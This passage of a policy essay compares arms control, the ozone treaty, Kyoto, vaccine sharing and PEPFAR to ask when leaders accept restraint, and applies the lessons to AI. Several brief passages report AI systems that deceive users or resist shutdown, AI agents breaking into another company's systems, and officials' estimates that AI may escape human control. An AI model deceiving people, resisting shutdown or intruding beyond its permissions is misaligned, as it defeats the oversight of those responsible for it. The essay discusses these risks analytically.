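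Four cases can't show which of these factors matters most. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four of them. The cases also influenced one another. Nixon could dismiss biological weapons because America had nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev could draw on the experience of earlier negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the rich history of 1946 amounts to a single observation, because one large shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how decision-makers reasoned instead of drawing lessons from the result.

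This selection of cases also makes leaders look good, because in each one somebody seriously proposed restraint and the government took up the idea in some form. A fairer sample would include the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build one. In January 1950 Truman discussed the question with three senior officials for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build one, and told them to go ahead.

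These cases show that hostile powers can agree to destroy weapons they value, so an arms race can sometimes be stopped. Nixon's example also shows that leaders don't have to be exceptionally moral for humanity to benefit. The cases don't show how often either happens.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A country that can already retaliate after any attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, but nobody has found a similar point at which more AI stops being useful. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than an AI project, and private companies do most of the work on AI. Everyone had seen what the bomb could do at Hiroshima before the 1946 talks began, while the dangers of AI may stay theoretical until it is too late. On military value and verification, AI looks more like the bomb in 1946, when leaders gave up nothing, than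 like biological weapons in 1969.

### After New START

The United States and Russia have far fewer nuclear weapons than they had in 1987. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of agreements between the two countries that both Republicans and Democrats supported. The last, New START, was signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range weapons, and expired on 5 February 2026.

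Russia had suspended its participation in New START three years earlier, hoping to discourage American aid to Ukraine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* says Russia still kept to the treaty's limits, and eventually offered to observe them for another year if America did the same. Trump rejected the offer. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), his administration wants talks that also include China.

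There is a serious argument for refusing another year of limits. China's arsenal is growing, and an agreement with Russia alone would not limit it. Inspections had also stopped, so the United States would have had to check Russian compliance with satellites and spies. But another year would have left time to negotiate, and the United States could have dropped the limits if Russia cheated. The refusal did Trump little political harm at home, where voters fear nuclear weapons less than they did in 1963. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that a senior American official has since suggested the country could enlarge its arsenal.

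No treaty has replaced New START. In February there was talk of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein's podcast, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026), but the two sides seemed to have little idea of what should follow. The number of warheads deployed worldwide is rising for the first time in several years, according to Militarnyi's *China, Russia, and North Korea Increase Deployed Nuclear Warheads, NATO Holds Steady* (2026).

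On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same statement in 1985. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks. China has always refused three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the others'. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding.

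In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball points out that the same countries, together with Britain and France, had gone further in 2022, when they named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and analysts thought he wanted the summit to restore his standing. Like Truman in 1946, he could benefit from being seen to talk about nuclear weapons without giving any up.

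The week before the summit, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the points they agreed on as UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials in international courts, and the old vow about nuclear war. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to think that formal nuclear talks would begin, with America alone or with China too, according to *Рябков* (Kommersant, 2026).

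## How did leaders handle ozone loss, climate change and pandemics?

With ozone loss, climate change and pandemics, the main temptation for governments is to let other countries pay for the solution, whereas a country that gives up a weapon worries about its enemies. Governments overcame this temptation when they acted to protect the ozone layer, which is now recovering. They have done much worse at limiting climate change and sharing vaccines, even though many of the same countries took part.

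### The ozone treaty

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Other scientists had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer.

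Americans reacted quickly to the threat of ozone loss, since skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is a small sacrifice. Shoppers cut their demand for aerosols by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, contrasts this with Europe, where the public was fairly indifferent. The British government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers, and European leaders accused the Americans of scaremongering. When the United States began to press for an international ban on CFC aerosols in 1983, it already had such a rule at home, so the proposal would cost it almost nothing.

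The evidence then became much stronger. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and in 1986 a detailed international review concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses. That year DuPont, the biggest CFC maker, came out in favour of an international freeze. One of its executives had earlier told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". Sunstein thinks it is still unclear why DuPont changed its position, but CFCs weren't especially profitable, and the company was making progress on substitutes that it could hope to sell worldwide. It wanted as many countries as possible to join, because its competitors could go on making CFCs in any that stayed out.

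President Reagan's officials still disagreed about whether to go beyond a freeze. A study by his economic advisers helped settle the argument by finding that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on the industry's own estimate. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring Americans $3,575 billion in benefits, according to figures Sunstein takes from Scott Barrett. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion.

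These benefits depend on some generous assumptions. The agency counted American skin cancer deaths up to 2165, projecting more than five million without controls, and gave distant deaths almost as much weight as early ones. Barrett's rough figures for the whole world, based on a Canadian study that stopped at 2060, show a net benefit of about $900 billion, much less than the agency expected for the United States alone. Even by his figures, the benefits are nearly five times the costs.

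Most of the benefit would arrive long after Reagan had left office, so a purely selfish president had little to gain from the treaty. But supporting it also carried little risk, because the cost was small and the main American producer was on his side. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action, and later ratified the treaty unanimously. Reagan's support shows how much easier restraint becomes when nobody powerful has a strong reason to fight it, but it is weak evidence about his character.

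In Montreal in September 1987, negotiators agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, a compromise between the 95% cut the Americans wanted and the freeze the Europeans preferred. To stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty, members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, who would lose both suppliers and customers. FERDI's *Rethinking climate change governance*, a set of slides from a French development foundation, describes the restrictions as a way to deter countries from staying out. Members had a selfish reason to enforce the restrictions, which protected their own companies from competitors who still used CFCs.

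Poorer countries needed extra incentives to join. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their use for ten years, up to a limit, before they had to make cuts. Richer members also set up a fund to help them, which Sunstein says started at $400 million. China and India joined in the early 1990s. The United States' share of the fund was very small compared with its benefits from the treaty, which were worth trillions of dollars.

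The treaty became stricter as substitutes for CFCs improved. Imperial Chemical Industries saw that it could profit from selling them, European governments began to support stricter limits, and in 1990 the members agreed to phase out several CFCs completely. Every country has now ratified the treaty. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles (ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)), but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to the weather and says the recovery is still on track.

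The ozone treaty's success is less relevant to an AI race than it may seem. Sunstein argues that the United States and several other countries would have gained by cutting CFCs whatever anyone else did, so the ozone problem was never a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty made those gains much larger, but the most important country, the United States, didn't have to act against its own interests to join.

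### Climate change

Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, farms, steelworks and almost every other part of an economy. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimates how much this matters. A handful of companies made CFCs and could switch to selling something else, but no company could have supplied the world with a replacement for fossil fuels in the 1990s.

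A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost early, while the benefit spreads across the world and over centuries. Governments failed to keep their early promises, as these incentives would suggest. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes a 1988 conference in Toronto whose participants wanted to cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the target themselves, but none of them did. By 2004, global emissions had risen by 32%.

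In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period. Five months later, negotiators in Kyoto agreed on a treaty that set limits only for rich countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never asked the Senate to ratify it, so its limits never bound the United States. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001.

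Sunstein compares the ozone figures with an influential estimate of Kyoto's effects by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars, but the gap between the two sets of figures is much too large for that to matter.

| What happens | Benefit to the US ($ billion) | Cost to the US ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the Montreal treaty | 3,575 | 21 |
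| The US makes the Montreal cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| All members carry out the Kyoto treaty | 12 | 325 |
| The US makes the Kyoto cuts alone | about 0 | 325 |

Kyoto's estimated benefits are tiny partly because the treaty was weak. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, so their estimate doesn't imply that climate change is harmless. They put the total damage from climate change at around $4 trillion, and others have put it much higher. Their estimates of the treaty's cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion with worldwide trading in emission permits to $852 billion with none. These figures are most useful as a guide to what American politicians believed at the time. No senator of either party supported ratification, and Sunstein doubts that Al Gore could have changed this if he had won the presidency in 2000.

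Other countries' promises were less generous than they looked. Russia only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level. The collapse of its economy had already reduced them by about 30%, and it could sell the difference. Germany and Britain had made much of their promised cuts before Kyoto. Canada's target required a real sacrifice, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30% above that target, and it later withdrew. Kyoto had no trade restrictions to discourage this. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, judged that the Montreal treaty had done more to limit greenhouse gases than Kyoto had, because CFCs also warm the planet.

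The United States championed ozone controls and Europe resisted them, but their positions reversed on climate change. This makes it hard to attribute either result to one side's leaders caring more about the planet.

### Two carbon taxes

A few governments have imposed visible climate costs on their voters. Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 as part of a reform that also cut income taxes. Industry paid a lower rate at first, and many households could switch from oil heating to district heating, which pipes hot water from a central plant. Governments of the left and the right have since raised the tax from about €25 a tonne to more than €100.

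Australia's carbon tax lasted two years. Julia Gillard, the prime minister, had promised before the 2010 election that her government would not introduce one. She then failed to win a majority and needed the support of the Greens, who wanted a carbon tax. Her government began charging large polluters A$23 per tonne of emissions in July 2012, and used much of the money for tax cuts and higher benefits. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election, and got parliament to repeal it in July 2014.

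Both governments compensated voters, so compensation alone doesn't explain why one tax survived. Gillard lacked the electoral safety that Jacobs considers necessary for long-term investment, and her broken promise gave Abbott an easy argument. Australia also had a powerful coal industry. The tax damaged her politically, but it is weak evidence that she was willing to sacrifice her career for the climate, because without the Greens' support she might not have been prime minister.

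### The Paris Agreement in 2026

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments tried to avoid Kyoto's problems by letting each country choose its own emissions target. The agreement has no penalty for missing a target. Nearly every country joined, but a treaty with such weak requirements gives them little reason to stay or to do more.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump withdrew in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. Iran, Libya and Yemen are also outside the agreement. Trump also announced that the United States would leave the 1992 climate convention, on which the agreement is based. President Obama had joined the agreement without a Senate vote, which he would probably have lost, so his successor could leave without one too.

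The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept all their promises. Forecasts ten years earlier were nearer 4°C. The treaty may deserve some of the credit for the improvement, but solar power also became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023. Lower prices allowed leaders who were unwilling to ask voters to pay more for electricity to build clean power stations, much as cheap substitutes had made it easier to give up CFCs.

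### Sharing vaccines

Leaders faced a much more immediate choice during the COVID-19 pandemic. COVAX, a scheme run by the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners, was supposed to buy vaccines on behalf of all countries and distribute them fairly, starting with enough for 20% of each country's population. But rich governments also made their own deals with manufacturers. By November 2020, before any large country had approved a vaccine based on full trials, countries with 14% of the world's people had reserved just over half of the doses for sale. Canada had reserved enough to vaccinate its population several times over.

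COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered a little over 900 million. India had stopped exports from the scheme's main supplier that spring, when its own epidemic became catastrophic. By the end of the year, only about 8% of people in low-income countries had received a dose, while rich countries were giving healthy adults their third. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries in the first year of vaccination if every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its population.

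The rich countries have a reasonable defence. Their early orders paid for factories and trials before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and everyone benefited. Few people would expect a government to leave its own nurses and pensioners unprotected to share vaccines equally. These arguments are much weaker as a defence of holding spare doses, or of vaccinating healthy young adults before nurses in other countries.

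RAND's European branch estimated in 2020 that rich countries would get back about $4.80 for every dollar they spent on supplying vaccines to poor countries, because rich economies depended on trade with poor ones. But voters still waiting for a vaccine would notice immediately if doses were sent abroad, while the recovery in trade would come later and few voters would connect it with those doses. Rich governments donated more once most of their citizens had been offered a vaccine, and the United States eventually gave more than 600 million doses.

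### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments promised to do better in the next pandemic. On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, though the United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part. Countries can't begin to ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

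Poorer countries may be the first to find a new virus, and manufacturers want samples and genetic sequences quickly. In return, under the agreement, participating manufacturers would set aside about 20% of their production for WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that. But a country would hand over the virus at the start of a pandemic and then have to wait months for the vaccines, when rich governments would be under the most pressure to keep them. Indonesia anticipated this problem in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples because it couldn't expect to afford the vaccine.

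That is why binding promises matter so much to poorer countries. Almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September talks brought up contracts (Cullinan (2026), *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The African countries want countries or regions to keep control of pathogen samples and data at all times. Manufacturers would get access only by signing a contract with WHO to share the benefits (Cullinan (2026), *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Some negotiators reply that manufacturers may be able to get the genetic sequences elsewhere. An EU negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan (2026), *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

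The African position makes sense after 2021, but any delay in sharing a virus gives it more time to spread. Contracts wouldn't guarantee doses either, because a company can promise them to WHO and its government can still ban exports, as India did.

Heads of government have given the talks plenty of encouragement. In June 2026, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged them to finish the annex, and in the autumn they endorsed a UN declaration that called for the same thing. This encouragement did not require any leader to promise doses. The September round ended without consensus, and *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush. After another round in November, governments aimed to have the annex ready for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize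 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

### PEPFAR: money for people who can't vote

In January 2003 President Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight HIV, mostly in Africa. Nearly 30 million Africans had the virus, and Bush said only 50,000 were receiving the medicine they needed. Congress agreed within four months, and the House of Representatives passed its bill by 375 votes to 41. The programme became known as PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief.

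The US government credits PEPFAR with saving about 26 million lives. That figure comes from models of what would have happened without it, and other donors and African governments also paid for some of the work. Independent studies cover shorter periods but compare outcomes across countries. Eran Bendavid and Jay Bhattacharya compared 12 African countries that PEPFAR concentrated on with 29 others, and estimated that it had prevented about 1.2 million deaths by the end of 2007, at roughly $2,450 each. A later study led by Bendavid used household surveys from nine of the countries and found about 740,000 fewer adult deaths from all causes between 2004 and 2008. Even by the lower estimate, the programme saved hundreds of thousands of people who had no vote in the United States.

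Bush acted partly out of conviction. He had his staff develop a much larger plan than most people in Washington expected, and there is no sign that he needed it to win in 2004. But some of his most important supporters wanted it too. Evangelical Christians with missions in Africa had begun to see fighting AIDS as a moral duty, and Jesse Helms, a conservative senator who had long opposed foreign aid, said he was ashamed of having done so little. To keep the support of religious conservatives, Congress reserved a third of the prevention money for programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. Bush also had foreign policy reasons. Officials feared that AIDS would destabilise African states, and goodwill would be useful because he was about to invade Iraq.

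The prospect of quick, visible results also helped. The drugs could get a dying patient back to work within months, and the price of a year's treatment had fallen from about $12,000 to under $300. No American industry stood to lose, and drug companies gained a customer. The $3 billion a year was a huge sum for HIV treatment in Africa but only about $10 per American.

PEPFAR kept the support of both parties for two decades, but it was easy to interrupt. In January 2025 Trump froze foreign aid. His administration soon made exceptions for life-saving treatment, but clinics had already lost staff, and much of the prevention work didn't resume. The administration then closed USAID, which had run a large part of the programme. When the White House asked Congress to cancel $400 million of PEPFAR's money that summer, senators refused. In September 2025 the administration announced plans to hand more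 of the work and the cost to the countries receiving aid. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency, had warned that a permanent end to American support could cause 4 million additional deaths by 2029.

### What made leaders cooperate

Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001 and proposed PEPFAR two years later. Foreigners would have received most of the benefit from both, so general indifference to foreigners can't explain his choices. He may have believed more strongly in one cause than the other, but Kyoto would also have cost far more, perhaps $325 billion compared with $15 billion for PEPFAR, and, unlike PEPFAR, it would have hurt powerful industries.

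The best predictor of cooperation in these cases was low cost, with no powerful group standing to lose. A large gain for the leader's own country also helped, and was probably decisive for the ozone treaty. It wasn't necessary for PEPFAR, and it wasn't enough to make rich countries share vaccines early, when the sacrifice was immediate and voters could see it. Restrictions on outsiders and payments to poorer countries brought more countries into the ozone treaty, but the United States already wanted that treaty. Nobody knows whether similar measures would have made the Kyoto Protocol succeed. There are too few cases to separate these causes properly, and Sunstein gives the same warning about his own comparison.

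Some AI safety measures may resemble the CFC ban. If researchers found a way to make powerful models safe at little cost, the leading companies might support a rule requiring it, and might profit when competitors had to catch up. Voters could reasonably suspect these companies of writing the rules for their own benefit, as the Europeans suspected DuPont. A long halt to AI development would be much more like Kyoto, because it would impose large early costs on some of the world's richest companies.

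Cooperation also lasted longer when people with political influence stood to lose if it ended. Once chemical companies had built factories for CFC substitutes, they had good reason to want the ban to continue. Most of the people who depended on PEPFAR, however, lived in Africa and had no way to punish an American president who cut it.

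## How much depends on the leader, and what changes a leader's mind?

Another Soviet leader might have kept the Oka missile, and another American president might have spent far less on HIV drugs for Africans. But it is hard to tell how much one person mattered, because countries don't change leaders at random. Voters and plotters often remove a leader when the economy is already doing badly, so a later recovery may have little to do with the new leader.

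### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. Such deaths can happen in good times or bad, so their timing is close to random. They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since economic trouble can provoke an assassination, and had enough data to study 57 of the remaining deaths.

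For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Growth varies in every country, so they squared each change, which made rises and falls count equally, and divided it by the amount that ordinary variation would produce. If leaders made no difference, the results should average about 1. They averaged 1.31. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the excess implies a leader effect of

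√(0.31 × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year.

This is the gain from replacing an average leader with one better than about 84% of leaders. After ten years, it would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been. When Jones and Olken repeated their analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual, which suggests that the deaths caused the changes.

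Jones and Olken detected the effect in autocracies, where it was about 2.1 points, but not in democracies. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year under his successors. The effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature, so institutions probably explain much of the difference between autocracies and democracies. But Jones and Olken would also have missed an effect in democracies if each leader resembled the last, as a vice-president often resembles the president.

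The result for democracies is only weak evidence that their leaders don't matter for AI, because it concerns economic growth, which no president controls. A few people can quickly make decisions about military AI or a deal with a rival, much as Truman approved the hydrogen bomb after a seven-minute discussion. Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in wars after leaders' deaths, but wars are too rare for this to be strong evidence.

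Even if the choice of leader matters, it may be hard to choose well. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimates each leader's own contribution to growth and finds that few of these contributions are statistically significant. Since decades of economic data rarely show which leaders were good for growth, a campaign is unlikely to show which candidate would handle superintelligence well.

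### Do politicians reason better than voters?

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether politicians are unusually good at making decisions by giving the same problems to citizens and to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. About 155 politicians took part in the first round and up to 382 in the second, according to the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

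| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble with lives, when the options describe people saved | 41% | 36% |
| Gamble with lives, when the options describe deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Put more money into a disappointing loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Keep whichever economic plan is already in place | 67% | 64% |
| Sum that would make a two-year wait worthwhile | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

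In a famous problem, a disease will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Politicians were almost twice as likely to choose the gamble when told that 400 people would die under the first programme than when told that 200 would be saved, although both descriptions mean the same thing. An adviser who tells a president that America is losing its lead in AI may therefore get a riskier decision than one who presents the same facts as a lead worth protecting.

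Sheffer and colleagues interpret the loan result as a tendency to keep spending because of money already lost, but I find this less convincing. Officials in the story predicted that the extra $100 million would be recovered along with the earlier losses, so anyone who believed them had a good reason to agree. Politicians were also slightly less willing to continue when the earlier loss was larger. They may trust officials more than citizens do.

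The last row matters most for short-termism. Participants chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years, and politicians were about as patient as everyone else. Asking them to imagine an approaching election raised the sum they wanted for waiting from $14.0 million to $14.7 million, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that short-termism comes more from the job than from the kind of person who takes it, although imagining an election doesn't put anyone's seat at risk.

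*In a League of Their Own* reviews other experiments, which have produced conflicting results on how far politicians differ from the public. None of the results here suggests that leaders are so much wiser than voters that we can rely on their judgement. The politicians studied also answered alone, whereas a head of government has staff who can catch a mistake or encourage it.

### Would a selfish leader act?

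Leaders might not need wisdom or kindness to prevent the worst outcome, since an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, argues that policymakers will accept a shutdown of AI development only if they realise their own children would otherwise die. On this view, the main obstacle is that leaders don't believe in the danger, and the most useful thing anyone can do is convince them.

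Extinction would remove the two gaps that usually separate a leader's interests from humanity's. Nobody could escape it by living in another country or, if it happened soon, by leaving office. Leaders who care about their children also look decades further ahead.

But a leader can believe in the danger and still go ahead. Suppose a leader would accept up to a 10% chance of dying to be sure of another term, and that restraining AI would lower the chance of winning that term by 20 percentage points. Restraint is then as bad for the leader as a 0.2 × 10% = 2% chance of dying. A purely selfish leader would choose it only if it reduced their own risk of death by more than two percentage points. They would have to believe that the danger was fairly large, that it would arrive in their lifetime, and that their own restraint would reduce it. The last is doubtful if a rival is going ahead anyway.

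The 10% figure is invented, but people who seek power do accept serious risks. Assassins killed 28 of the 1,108 leaders in Jones and Olken's data, and another 21 died in coups. Together that is more than 4%, yet people still sought the job. Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, yet he ordered a blockade, perhaps because the alternatives looked worse.

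Leaders may also think that only other countries' AI will go wrong. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda asking a witness whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and then whether any country might, "including our own". Worrying only about foreign systems is more convenient because it can justify building faster at home.

Most AI harms would spare the person in charge. A disaster that killed 10 million people would be one of the worst in history, but it would kill only about one person in 800, and a head of government would have better protection than most. Mass unemployment wouldn't kill leaders, and AI surveillance might help them stay in power.

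Self-preservation motivates a leader to prevent human extinction if the leader thinks extinction is likely and preventable. It gives them little reason to address smaller catastrophes or share AI's benefits.

### What officials already believe

If disbelief were the only obstacle, officials who took the danger seriously would be pressing for action. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 US national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked in government or still did. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

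The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, and how much risk of one was acceptable. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. Some put it exactly at that level, so fewer than 61% thought the risk was too high. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would kill 10 million people or more by 2050.

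The respondents may be more worried than their colleagues. The institute, a US think tank, found them through professional contacts, and 111 of the 350 people it invited took part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the work. However, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the survey closed before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and that news might have raised the numbers.

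The survey's central finding, according to the report's foreword, is a "gap between judgment and action". Respondents strongly supported mandatory regulation anonymously, but this hasn't led to widespread public calls for it. They also said that no institution had a way to act on a warning that AI was escaping control. Fear may change little about what an official does if they have no procedure to follow and a career to protect.

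In Appraise's *MP survey 2023*, 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has since given 140 introductory briefings to British legislators or their staff. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls their surprise at learning that AI systems which deceive users or resist shutdown were not programmed to do so.

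Staff and MPs had warned her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but by February 2026 more than 100 legislators had signed. The first ten were the hardest to persuade, and after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to their colleagues. Legislators seem to have needed to know that the statement was safe to make in public, as well as true.

This account comes from a campaigner and covers only people who agreed to meet her. They risked little by signing, since the statement asked for binding regulation that the British government had already promised. One legislator interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A head of government could do much more than a backbencher.

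Some legislators in the US and Britain have begun to voice fears about advanced AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, reports that in April 2026 Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked experts whether the AI race meant "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). British legislators sought a ban the same month, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes one who called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". So some politicians do act on their beliefs, but none of these people runs a government.

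### What changed Reagan's mind

In October 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" (Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983). About 100 million Americans watched the film the following month. Four years later, Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

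The historian Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that a film Reagan watched was one of several events in autumn 1983 that led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Another was Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November that alarmed Soviet officials, some of whom feared it was cover for a real attack. In January 1984 Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

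Reagan's diary makes the film's influence even less clear. He first concluded from the film that America needed to do all it could to have a deterrent, as well as prevent a war. In his entry for 18 November, he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to "keep on doing what we're doing". He was more shaken that day by a military briefing on the plan for nuclear war, which he had requested two years earlier. His horror of nuclear weapons also predated the film. The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* points out that he had talked about abolishing them since the 1960s.

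What Reagan wrote about the Soviets does look new. In the same November entry, he described them as so "paranoid about being attacked" that America ought to tell them it had no such intention. He also discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. A leader who learns only that a weapon is terrible may want more of it to deter the enemy. But a leader who also learns that the enemy is frightened has a reason to expect restraint in return, which a player in the stag hunt needs before cooperating.

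An American president might learn as much from good evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI as from another demonstration of what AI can do. But Reagan had to wait four years for Gorbachev to take power, and a president with a two-year lead in AI might not have that long.

### Advice and crises

Scientific advisers can change a leader's mind more reliably than television can, but their record is mixed. Reagan's economic advisers helped win the argument for the ozone treaty, but Oppenheimer's committee couldn't stop the hydrogen bomb. In both cases the leader wanted to know what the country would give up by holding back, and scientists who could speak only about the danger could give only part of the answer.

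Governments also have trouble getting independent advice about AI. Respondents in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey complained that officials lacked technical expertise and relied on the companies they were supposed to check. One described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". A president who hears about AI's dangers mainly from the people selling it has some reason to discount their warnings, and even more reason to discount their assurances that it is safe.

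A disaster may persuade leaders when advice doesn't. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may be possible only after a crisis, when opponents lose their ability to block it. Its two precedents are the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 and the 2008 financial crisis. Chernobyl led to stronger international safety norms and duties to share information, and governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. After the financial crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital. Experts had understood both risks beforehand. The AI incidents of summer 2026 had a similar but milder effect. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes proposals from both parties.

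Frightened leaders want to act quickly, and a rule made quickly may be a bad one. In late 2010 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors. Three days after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, she suspended the extension, and Germany soon decided to close all its reactors. It then burned more coal and gas than it would have if the reactors had kept running, and pollution from coal kills people every year. Merkel has a doctorate in quantum chemistry, so a lack of scientific education is unlikely to explain her decision.

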